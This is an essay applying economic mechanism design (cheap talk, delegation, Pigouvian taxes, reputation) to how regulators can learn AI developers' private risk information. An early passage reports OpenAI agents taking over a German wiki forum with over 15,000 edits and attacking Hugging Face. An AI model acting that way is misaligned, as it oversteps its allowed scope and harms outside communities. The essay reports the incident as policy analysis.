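# Eliciting private risk information from AI developers through disclosure without monetary transfers

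## What does the regulator need to know, and why can it not simply pay for the truth?

The companies that build advanced AI systems usually know more about the dangers of those systems than the governments that oversee them, because developers run the tests and see what goes wrong. A regulator, meaning whatever public body decides how far to restrict a system or an industry, learns much of what it knows from the developer. Economists have long studied similar problems in auctions, taxation and the regulation of firms, and their standard remedy is to pay the informed party for candour or charge it for dishonesty. Without such payments, the regulator has only reports, evidence and its own decisions to work with. How much it can still learn depends on how far its interests differ from the developer's, whether anyone can check what the developer says, and whether the regulator can commit in advance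 to how it will react.

### A release decision in June 2026

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, and initially released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices had asked for the limit on security grounds, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on July 8 that the wider rollout would start the next day, ending the limit after about two weeks.

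Some of the government's information came from OpenAI itself, which had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. The company's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), gives some of the results. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its own safety framework, but conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

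Test results are only part of what a developer knows. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists other information that developers could usefully report, along with safety evaluations from before and after release. The list includes incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, plans for upcoming training runs, and cases where the company's own safety procedures failed or went unused. Outsiders learn much of this only if the developer discloses it. In September 2026 outside researchers documented how OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had taken over a German wiki forum and made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the event because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Fortune (2026) reported the same month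 that the agents' rogue activity was more widespread than people had believed, and that OpenAI had so far given details of only one attack, on the open-source platform Hugging Face.

Some of the private information is closer to opinion than to fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure by Anthropic, where senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the company's reported risk level. Anthropic blacked out one incident in the disclosure entirely. The disclosure also covers a model somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 that had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. An outsider who saw only the final risk level would miss all of this. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* points out that outsiders also see little of how companies use their most capable models internally.

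The regulator could find these things out for itself to some extent, but the American testing body is tiny. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader.

This matters because the developer and the regulator only partly want the same thing. OpenAI doesn't want its model to break into hospitals, and the government doesn't want to keep a useful tool from the people who defend computer networks, which was one of OpenAI's complaints about the limited preview. But the developer gets the revenue from a launch and the lead over its rivals, while most of the harm from an attack falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) presents a simple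 model of this conflict, in which a society has N households and one developer, and each copy of the AI system in use does a little harm to every one of them. The developer releases the system if the price a user will pay exceeds the harm to the developer alone. A planner who cares about everybody releases it only if the value to the user exceeds N + 1 times that harm. Both release the system when the harm is very small, and neither does when it is very large. When the harm is between these extremes, the developer releases a system that society would be better off without.

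### A running example

A simplified model lets us measure what the regulator gains or loses. Let the risk level r be a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (worst). The developer knows r, but the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator chooses a restriction x, from 0 (free release) to 1 (full ban), and wants x to equal r. Its loss is (x − r)², so restricting a system too much is as bad as restricting it too little by the same amount, and large errors are disproportionately worse than small ones.

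The developer comes in two variants. In variant A, it wants a restriction 0.1 lower than the regulator does, a gap called its bias, and its loss is the squared distance from that target. If the risk is 0.6, the regulator wants a restriction of 0.6 and the developer wants 0.5. This developer resembles a company that worries about accidents but gives them too little weight. In variant B, the developer wants as little restriction as possible whatever the risk, as a company might if it must launch to survive, and its loss rises by one unit for each unit of restriction. Real developers presumably fall somewhere between the two, and much of what disclosure can achieve depends on where they fall.

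With no information, the regulator's best choice is the middle, x = 0.5. Its expected loss is then the average of (0.5 − r)² over all values of r, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. With perfect information, the loss would be zero. If the regulator uses a disclosure scheme sensibly, its expected loss falls somewhere between those two figures.

The regulator cannot rely on asking the developer for the risk level and restricting accordingly, because developers can gain by misreporting. In variant A, a developer whose risk is 0.6 reports 0.5 and gets exactly the restriction it prefers. In variant B, every developer reports 0.

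### Mechanisms and honest reports

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such failures. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's public introduction written when three of the field's founders won the economics prize, defines a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. "Tell us the risk and we will set the restriction to match" is a mechanism, though a bad one. Private information is whatever a participant knows and the designer does not, here r. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. A mechanism that asks for private information directly is incentive compatible if honesty is an equilibrium, so that a developer does at least as well by reporting the true r as by reporting anything else.

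The central result is the revelation principle: whatever a regulator can achieve with any mechanism, it can also achieve by asking developers for their risk and making honesty their best choice. Suppose that under a complicated scheme of hearings, forms and appeals, a developer with risk 0.6 does best by exaggerating at some points and staying silent at others, and ends up with restriction 0.4. The regulator can replace the scheme with a single question and a promise that each answer leads to the restriction a developer with that risk would have received before, so "0.6" leads to 0.4. The developer gains nothing by lying, because it could already have obtained any other developer's restriction by imitating that developer in the old scheme. The principle is useful mostly for ruling outcomes out, since if no honest scheme can reach an outcome, no other procedure can either. It requires the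 regulator to keep to its announced rule after hearing the report, which is hard for a government.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply this approach directly to AI, using money as the incentive. A provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which ties the price it may charge to how its system performs on test data. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider whose system breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back the fee, and so chooses to stay out of the market without having to be caught. They prove that such a scheme can sort providers perfectly only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing (plus a technical condition). Otherwise a provider could alternate between two bad models and pass. A checklist where failing any one requirement means failing overall typically violates the mixture condition.

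### What a payment would do

A transfer is a payment in either direction that depends on what the developer reports. In variant A a very simple one works. Let the developer report m, set the restriction equal to m, and charge a fee of 0.2 × (1 − m), so that claiming to be safer costs more. The developer now minimises

(m − r + 0.1)² + 0.2 × (1 − m),

and the minimum is at m = r exactly. A developer with risk 0.6 that tells the truth bears a loss of 0.01 from a restriction slightly too tight for its taste and pays a fee of 0.08, which makes 0.09. If it reports 0.5 it gets its favourite restriction but pays 0.10. Honesty is cheaper, and the regulator's expected loss falls from 0.083 to zero. The fee has to rise at twice the bias, so the regulator must know the bias, but if it is slightly wrong about the bias the report is only slightly off.

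Variant B is harder. Every developer there dislikes restriction equally, whatever its risk, so any combination of fee and restriction that appeals to the most dangerous developer appeals just as much to the safest. The best a fee on reports can do is to leave them all indifferent, and then honesty is a favour. To get a firm reason for honesty the payment has to depend on something connected with the truth. Suppose r is the probability of a serious accident. The regulator first compensates the developer for the restriction it accepts, and later charges it k × (m − h)², where h is 1 if the accident happens and 0 if not. On average that charge is lowest when m equals the true probability, so the developer reports it. The size of k matters a great deal. If the regulator underestimates by 20% how much a unit of restriction costs the developer, then with k = 1 the report comes out 0.1 too low.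 With k = 0.1 it would come out a full unit too low, which means everyone reports zero. (The scheme also needs the system to stay in use, since a banned model never has the accident that would grade the report.)

So the regulator can, in theory, use money to elicit private risk information, but in the harder case this works only if the charges are large and the regulator can collect them afterwards. Meeting these conditions is difficult for catastrophic risks.

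### Taxing the harm

The best-known version of the idea, a Pigouvian tax, needs no report. It charges a firm for the harm it does to others, and the firm then uses its private knowledge in everyone's interest because the harm has become its own cost. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) argues for AI taxes of this and other kinds as a complement to regulation, citing the revenue and the audit and enforcement systems that tax authorities already have. Guerreiro and colleagues confirm the textbook result in their model. If developer and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the realised harm makes the developer test and release exactly as a planner would.

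The first problem is that a developer cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $500 million, a hundredth of that. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay judgment-proof, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem" for disasters so large that few if any parties could pay for the damage afterwards. Human extinction would leave nobody to collect. One proposal is for courts to add punitive damages for smaller accidents that are correlated with the catastrophic risk. Trout doubts that this would work, because it might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, the correlated accidents may be hard to find, and a company might consider good lawyers a safer investment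 than precautions.

The second problem is that the developer and the regulator may disagree about the risk. A developer who honestly believes its system is harmless expects to pay no tax on realised harm and behaves as if the tax did not exist. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax charged in advance, on the harm the regulator expects, could correct for this, but only if the regulator adds a surcharge that depends on how optimistic the developer is, which it cannot observe. If the regulator asks, the developer pretends to be more pessimistic than it is in order to pay less, the reverse of the usual worry that companies play risks down. When the developer's beliefs are private, no flat tax per licence sold produces the right amount of early testing. A tax that confiscates all revenue from the wrong choice would, but it amounts to a ban, and Guerreiro and colleagues prefer to have the regulator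 control testing and release directly.

This second argument has limited reach because its model assumes that both sides hold their starting beliefs dogmatically and that the planner judges everything by society's beliefs. The regulator therefore has no reason to learn from the developer's optimism. A developer that privately holds bad test results is a different case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) comes closer to it. In that paper, the developer learns privately about harms and benefits over time, and the regulator, which may use taxes or subsidies, does not know what the developer might learn. Here too, protection comes from a quantity limit. The policy with the best guaranteed result leaves research untaxed at the margin up to a hard limit and then stops it. Other schemes can fail without bound, because in the worst case the developer keeps receiving weak good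 news and continues.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout's own proposal is to charge developers before any harm occurs, since they may be unable to pay for it afterwards. Every developer that trains a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. The US government already indemnifies nuclear plants, but it set those fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure, so running a plant more carefully did not lower its fee. Trout wants the fee to fall when the risk does. That requires an estimate of the risk, and the developers who pay the fee are among those with the best information about it.

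The proposed answer is to survey experts, including developers, and score their answers with the Bayesian truth serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what the others will say. Answers score higher when they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People tend to take their own view as a sign of what others think, so someone who holds an opinion will expect the group to underestimate how widespread it is, and will expect to score highest by stating it. Honesty is an equilibrium if each respondent thinks enough of the others are honest too.

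Developers also want the fee to be low. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh that motive, or excluding a developer's answer when calculating its fee. Independent experts should far outnumber developers, and the government should fine collusion heavily and reward those who report it.

The scheme may be the best available for pooling partial knowledge from across a field, but it looks weaker for the kind of knowledge at stake in June 2026. The truth serum rewards answers that are surprisingly common, and a fact that only one company knows won't be a common answer. Leaving the developer's answer out of the calculation of its fee removes its reason to lie, but also excludes the best-informed respondent. Trout's sample question is about the chance of a disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing, so a bad test result on one model would affect the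 fee only by shifting opinion about all such models.

### What governments can actually charge

Even a perfect fee on every training run would presumably need a statute to authorise it, as mandatory licensing appears to. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to see new models early. One analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, highlights the clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Another analysis in the journal argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a regime without a statute to support it.

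The government did have the power to ask and, in some cases, to restrict. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that in early June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models. OpenAI, by contrast, described its limited preview as voluntary. Neither company paid or received a sum that varied with what it reported. This is close to the running example, in which a developer reports and the regulator can restrict it. But it lacks the fixed rule that a mechanism requires, since, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not published its review framework in October.

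In practice, disclosure regimes include some monetary transfers. Several current laws fine developers for breaking a reporting duty, and such a fine is strictly a transfer because whether the developer pays depends on what it reported. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the accusation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, put the possible penalty at millions of dollars. A developer considering a false report would compare the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that anyone finds out, with the value of an earlier or freer launch. If the state manages to impose a fine of a few million dollars one time in ten, the expected fine is a few hundred thousand dollars, and it falls to zero if nobody can ever check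 the report.

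## What can the regulator learn from statements it cannot check?

The regulator cannot check much of what a developer might report. A company can say that its staff think a model very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, or that they regard an alarming test result as a fluke, and the regulator may never find out whether they really think so. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because making them involves no expense and nobody can check them. Cheap talk removes more than half of the regulator's expected loss in variant A of the running example, but in variant B the regulator should ignore all of it.

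### Why exact answers fail and vague ones work

In variant A, a regulator that takes reports at face value gets reports that are 0.1 too low. If it corrects for this by adding 0.1 to every report, a developer with a risk of 0.6 reports 0.4 and still gets the restriction it prefers, 0.5. If the regulator adds 0.2, the developer reports 0.3. Whatever correction the regulator chooses, the developer understates its risk by 0.1 more than that, so there is no equilibrium in which the developer reports exact figures and the regulator infers the true risk from them.

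*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that in every equilibrium the informed party divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The theorem is correct, but the original proof contained mistakes, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) use what is in effect variant A as their leading example, except that the informed party there wants a higher number than the decision maker does, while here it wants a lower one.

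Suppose the developer says either "low" or "high", and says "low" whenever its risk is below some boundary c. On hearing "low", the regulator knows only that the risk lies between 0 and c, so its best restriction is the middle of that range, c/2. On hearing "high" it chooses (1 + c)/2. For the boundary to hold, a developer whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the two answers. If it preferred "low", so would a developer with slightly more risk, and the boundary would move up. This developer wants a restriction of c − 0.1, and its loss depends only on how far the actual restriction is from that. It is therefore indifferent when c − 0.1 lies halfway between the two restrictions on offer:

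c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

The solution is c = 0.7. "Low" then leads to a restriction of 0.35 and "high" to 0.85. The developer at the boundary would like 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both.

A developer with a risk of 0.8 wants a restriction of 0.7. Answering "high" gets it 0.85, and the only other answer gets it 0.35. Since 0.85 is closer to 0.7, it truthfully answers "high". This works because its bias is small, and the only available lie would lower the restriction by far more than the developer wants.

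The regulator's expected loss is now (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 when it has no information. The developer's expected loss falls by the same amount, since in both cases it equals the regulator's plus 0.01. "Low" is less informative than "high" because it covers 70% of all systems, while "high" covers only 30%. Developers have a motive to say "low", so the regulator can believe that answer only if it covers a wide range of risk levels.

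A third answer is impossible. The same calculation for any two neighbouring intervals shows that the safer one must be wider by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would have widths w, w − 0.4 and w − 0.8, and for these to add up to 1 the last would have to be less than zero. With a smaller bias there is room for more answers:

| Developer's bias | Most answers possible | Risks covered by the safest answer | Regulator's expected loss |
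|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

The wording of the answers hardly matters. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of the field, that everyone in an interval might make the same extreme claim. Every developer with a risk below 0.7 could announce that its model poses no meaningful risk at all. For most of them this would be a lie in the ordinary sense, but a regulator that knew the bias would read it as "below 0.7" and respond correctly. The same sentence from a company with a bias of 0.2 would mean "below 0.9". So the regulator has to know something about a company's motives to interpret its assurances.

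There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the regulator learns nothing. If the regulator ignores all statements, the developer has no reason to make them informative, so the regulator is right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel argue for the equilibrium with the most intervals because both sides prefer it before the developer learns its risk. But the two sides need not end up there, and Iakovlev (2026) shows in *Adversarial Elicitation* that even a regulator fully bound to a decision rule cannot rule out babbling.

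More complex procedures add little in variant A. Blume and colleagues describe schemes in which a neutral go-between garbles the messages, for example by sometimes replacing the developer's answer with a random one. This can help because a developer with a dangerous system has less to fear from an answer that might be random. But at a bias of 0.1, even the best go-between reduces the regulator's expected loss only from 0.031 to 0.030.

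### When the developer always wants less restriction

In variant B, if two answers led to even slightly different restrictions, every developer would give the answer with the lighter one. All the answers that developers give must therefore lead to the same restriction, which can only be 0.5, and the regulator's expected loss stays at 0.083.

This result depends on the regulator having only one restriction to set. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that an expert with fixed preferences can still make credible comparisons. Suppose the developer knows two unrelated risks, one from cyberattacks and one from biological weapons, and the regulator sets a separate restriction for each. The developer dislikes both restrictions equally. If the developer says the cyber risk is greater, the regulator's best estimates are 2/3 for cyber and 1/3 for biology, and if it says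 the opposite, they are reversed. The restrictions add up to 1 either way, so the developer has no reason to lie. The regulator's expected loss on each risk falls from 0.083 to 0.056.

If the developer minds cyber restrictions four times as much, this simple comparison fails because the developer would always name biology. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some other comparison always works. The dividing line has to tilt until naming biology increases biological restrictions four times as much as it reduces cyber restrictions. With linear preferences like these, an expert who knows about several hazards can reveal almost everything about all but one dimension.

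The regulator can find out where the danger mainly lies but not how great it is overall, which matters most for a release decision, because the comparison works only if the developer's total burden is the same whatever it says. The regulator must also know how the developer weighs one restriction against another. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, cite a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that slight uncertainty about those weights destroys every informative equilibrium of this type. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's extensions, however, communication survives if the regulator is nearly certain of the developer's preferences, or if there are only a few possible sets of preferences and more hazards than sets. Diehl and Kuzmics's result seems closer to the regulator's position, since a regulator can be confident that a company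 dislikes both restrictions without knowing the rate at which the company would trade one for the other.

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows another way for such a sender to be credible when the decision maker has a few separate options. Suppose a lawmaker can pass reform 1, reform 2 or neither. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure it is good. A think tank knows which one is good, but its payoff is 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from neither, whichever reform is good. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

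The solution is to make the recommendation of reform 2, which the think tank is tempted to give, less reliable. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. A lawmaker who hears this recommendation is exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent about passing it, and passes it half the time. The think tank's average payoff is then 1, the same as from an honest recommendation of reform 1, so it has no reason to deviate. A company with two models awaiting release, only one of which is safe, could advise a regulator in the same way.

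This arrangement is fragile, and it requires the regulator to make a safety decision partly at random. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that with fixed preferences, and under some technical assumptions, cheap talk that affects the decision almost always produces an outcome that is worse for both sides than some alternative. Steg and colleagues find that the sender's best payoff survives some slight changes to its preferences, but that no equilibrium with useful communication survives all of them. According to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023), some of these equilibria can also fail if the regulator has a little information of its own. A trusted mediator sometimes improves on direct talk, but *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) proves that when the sender would gain from committing to a verifiable test, no mediator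 relying on unverifiable reports can secure the whole gain.

### Allow or ban

Many real decisions are closer to a yes or no than to a choice of level. Suppose the regulator can only allow a system or ban it. Allowing a system with risk r is worth 0.4 − r to the regulator and 0.7 − r to the developer, and a ban is worth 0 to both. The regulator therefore wants a system released only if its risk is below 0.4, and the developer only if it is below 0.7. Because these payoffs are linear in risk, the regulator needs to know only the average risk of the systems it is deciding about. Without further information that average is 0.5, so the regulator bans every system.

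Now the developer may say "safe" or "dangerous". It says "safe" whenever it wants to release its system, which is when the risk is below 0.7. These systems have an average risk of 0.35, below the regulator's limit, so the regulator believes the statement and allows release. The regulator gains 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 on average, compared with 0.08 if it could see the risk. But three in seven of the released systems have a risk between 0.4 and 0.7, and the regulator would have banned them had it known.

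If the developer's own limit is 0.9, the same word covers systems with an average risk of 0.45. That is above the regulator's limit of 0.4, so the regulator bans them anyway and the statement changes nothing. The statement stops making a difference once the developer's limit passes 0.8, twice the regulator's. A regulator can believe a developer's assurance about risks that the developer would itself refuse to run, because the developer would have held back a system that posed them.

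Warnings are easier to believe than assurances of safety. Suppose the regulator's limit is 0.6, so it allows every system by default. A developer with a limit of 0.9 warns the regulator only when its system's risk is above 0.9. The regulator can safely act on the warning because a developer that wanted to sell its system would not have given it. But warnings from such a developer are rare, and systems with risks between 0.6 and 0.9 are released without one, even though they exceed the regulator's limit.

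The model by Guerreiro and colleagues gives a rough idea of how demanding the condition is. Its developer tolerates N + 1 times as much harm as a society of N households would. If all levels of harm are equally likely, the developer's claim that a system is safe is informative only when N + 1 is no more than 2, which means a society of one household. Real companies have more at stake than an average household, for instance from lost customers and lawsuits, but the gap between the harm they tolerate and the harm society tolerates would have to shrink a great deal.

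Assuming that all risk levels are equally likely may understate how much the regulator can learn. Suppose four systems in five have a risk of 0.1, the fifth has a risk of 1, and the regulator accepts risks up to 0.2. The average risk is 0.28, so an uninformed regulator bans them all. A developer that accepts risks up to 0.9 says "safe" only about the systems with a risk of 0.1, so the regulator can believe it completely, although their limits are far apart. How much the regulator can learn therefore depends on how many systems have risks that the developer would accept but the regulator would not. There are perhaps few such cases when the danger is that a model sabotages the company's own research, but there could be many when the danger is that it helps strangers write malware. A judgment-proof company also has less reason to hold back a risky system than the size of the possible catastrophe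 suggests. OpenAI's statement in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below its "Cyber Critical" threshold informed the government only to the extent that OpenAI would have held back a model above it.

### What people do in the laboratory

All this assumes that both sides calculate perfectly and care only about the outcome. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang 2003, published in a journal in 2006) tested the theory on students at UCLA. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender passed a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, and senders earned most if the action was higher than the number by a known gap. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

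The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means the message or action follows the secret number perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Gap | Number and message: theory | Observed | Number and action: theory | Observed | Receiver's points: theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
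| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Less information gets through as interests diverge, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But senders reveal more than the model predicts, except at the smallest gap in interests, where it already allows complete honesty. At a gap of 4, their messages should be worthless, but they clearly still carry information.

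A regulator could still do worse by relying on such messages than by ignoring them, as the receivers did at a gap of 4. They averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. The senders earned 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages did contain information, but the receivers didn't discount them enough. When the message was 5, for example, the true number averaged only 3.25. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned to do better over a session of 31 rounds.

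Other experiments found similar results. Blume and colleagues describe one by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which sellers who knew the quality of an asset could make unverifiable claims about it. There were more sales than theory predicts, mostly because gullible buyers bid too much. In another, by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, a camera tracked the senders' eyes, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which might be a sign of guilt or just mental effort.

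If people reveal more than theory predicts because they dislike lying, a regulator might be able to count on some of the same reluctance inside companies. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tries to separate this explanation from the possibility that people misjudge each other. Senders saw one of two colours and, according to theory, should have communicated nothing. Two people played each role as a team and exchanged opinions on what to do, which let the experimenters see their reasoning. Each person also reported private information in a separate task with no opponent, where only a preference for honesty could keep them truthful.

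Honesty in the solo task barely predicted honesty in the game, and concern for the other player's earnings made no detectable difference. Most of the truthful senders chose what they thought would earn them the most, given what they expected the receivers to believe, but those expectations were often wrong. Such honesty will presumably be less common when the sender is a company whose lawyers and policy staff have thought hard about how officials will react. The receivers' mistake may be more relevant, since a regulator that partly believes a strongly biased developer can do worse than one that ignores it.

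### Does reputation make talk credible?

Unlike the students at UCLA, developers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly. A company that misleads the government about one model will want the government to believe it about the next. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, analyse a "fool me once, shame on you" strategy, in which the regulator believes the developer until it catches a lie and then ignores everything the developer says. If the truth comes out after each decision and the developer cares enough about the future, complete honesty can be an equilibrium.

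In variant A the threat of being ignored is a strong deterrent. The developer gains at most 0.01 from a lie, but it loses an average of 0.083 on every later release if the regulator ignores it. If the developer gives each release 90% of the weight of the one before, losing the regulator's trust lowers its total payoff by 0.75. Lying then leaves it worse off on average if the chance of exposure is above about 1.3%.

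In variant B, threatening to ignore a developer's future reports does not deter lying. A developer that is ignored gets a restriction of 0.5 every time, and one that tells the truth gets 0.5 on average, so being ignored is no worse. The regulator would have to threaten something worse, such as banning the company's next few systems whatever their risk. A developer with a risk of 1 avoids one unit of restriction by reporting 0, and each such ban adds half a unit on average. Deterring this lie would therefore take more than two bans if every lie were discovered, and more than twenty if only one in ten were. Each ban would also hurt the regulator, because its expected loss from banning a system regardless of risk is 0.333, four times its expected loss when it knows nothing.

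Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt that a regulator would carry out either threat, because after a lie both sides would often do better by making up and starting again. Their model fits a government that depends on a handful of companies for its information and cannot replace them. They prove that if the two sides can renegotiate, the decision maker can never get close to the result it would get if the expert were fully honest and it could act freely on what it learned. The best it can do is a compromise in which the expert tells the truth and the decision maker deliberately doesn't make full use of it. In variant A, if the regulator gave up half the bias by setting the restriction 0.05 too low, its loss would be 0.0025, compared with 0.031 from a single conversation. When the expert has fixed preferences, as in variant B, the decision maker does worse the more uncertain it was to begin with, which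 is discouraging for regulating a technology as new as AI.

A developer's concern for its reputation can also limit what it discloses if the regulator is unsure what the developer wants. Kivinen and Kuzmics point to earlier models by Sobel (1985) and Morris (2001), in which an adviser holds back some of what it knows because it cares how it looks. A company might keep quiet about a real danger, for example, because it fears the regulator will think it is exaggerating to burden smaller rivals.

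The more serious difficulty is that the regulator can judge a developer's past statements only if the truth comes out. Sometimes it does. Outside researchers exposed the activity of OpenAI's agents on a German wiki forum, and anyone who had relied on the company's earlier disclosures could revise their opinion of them. Statements about small probabilities are harder to check. Suppose a developer claims that each of its releases has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The chance of twenty releases without a disaster is 99.8% at the claimed rate and 98% at the true rate, so the regulator can learn almost nothing from a clean record.

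The calculation for variant A also assumed that the present release matters about as much as later ones. If it matters a hundred times as much, the gain from lying rises from 0.01 to 1 while the loss from no longer being trusted stays at 0.75, so the developer gains by lying even if it is certain to be caught. A developer might tell the truth about ten minor models and then use the trust it had earned to get a dangerous one released. If the harm is bad enough to destroy the company, the regulator also can't punish the lie by disbelieving the company about later releases, because there won't be any.

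## What does the regulator gain by binding itself in advance?

In variant A, a developer that admits to a risk of 0.6 gets a restriction of 0.6 but wants 0.5, so it keeps its answers vague. It would reveal more if it could count on the regulator not to make full use of the answer. Commitment is the regulator's ability to make such a promise credible. The regulator announces in advance how it will respond to each report, then does so even if it would by then prefer a different response. In variant A, this reduces the regulator's expected loss to about 0.0087, compared with 0.031 from cheap talk. In variant B, a promise about the restriction alone achieves nothing.

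### Letting the developer choose

If the regulator promises a particular restriction for every possible report, the developer will send whichever report leads to the restriction it likes best. The regulator could get the same result without reports by publishing a list of permitted restrictions and letting the developer pick one. Economists call this delegation, and Bengt Holmström began the formal study of it in the 1970s. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the problem always takes this form when a decision maker faces an informed but biased party and cannot promise payments that depend on what that party does.

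If the list contains every restriction from 0 to 1, the developer picks a restriction 0.1 below its risk, or 0 if its risk is under 0.1. The regulator's expected loss is then 0.0093, already less than a third of its loss under cheap talk.

It can do slightly better by ruling out the lightest restrictions. Let f be the minimum. A developer with a risk above f + 0.1 still gets its favourite restriction, which costs the regulator 0.01. Every developer with a lower risk picks f. Adding up the losses over all risk levels gives

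(f³ + 0.1³)/3 + 0.01 × (0.9 − f),

where the first term comes from the developers at the minimum and the second from the rest. Raising f slightly increases the first term at the rate f² and reduces the second at the rate 0.01. The best minimum is therefore the one where f² = 0.01, which is f = 0.1, and the expected loss is 0.0087.

The right minimum restriction is 0.1 because developers with risks between 0 and 0.2 all choose the minimum, and their average risk is 0.1, so the regulator would pick that restriction for them anyway.

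Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the other 80% of systems. The regulator can work out their risk exactly by adding 0.1 to the restriction the developer chose, but it has promised to leave the restriction 0.1 too low. It accepts the resulting loss of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 in exchange for the information. The other 0.0007 comes from the safest fifth of systems, which the regulator cannot tell apart. The developer's expected loss also falls, from 0.041 under cheap talk to 0.003.

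Removing options from the middle of the list would not help. If the regulator prohibited restrictions between 0.4 and 0.6, a developer that wanted 0.45 would choose 0.4 and one that wanted 0.55 would choose 0.6. The average restriction would stay the same, but the errors would vary more, raising the regulator's loss on these systems from 0.01 to 0.013.

In this example the best minimum always equals the bias, up to a bias of 0.5:

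| Developer's bias | Regulator's loss under cheap talk | Regulator's loss with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
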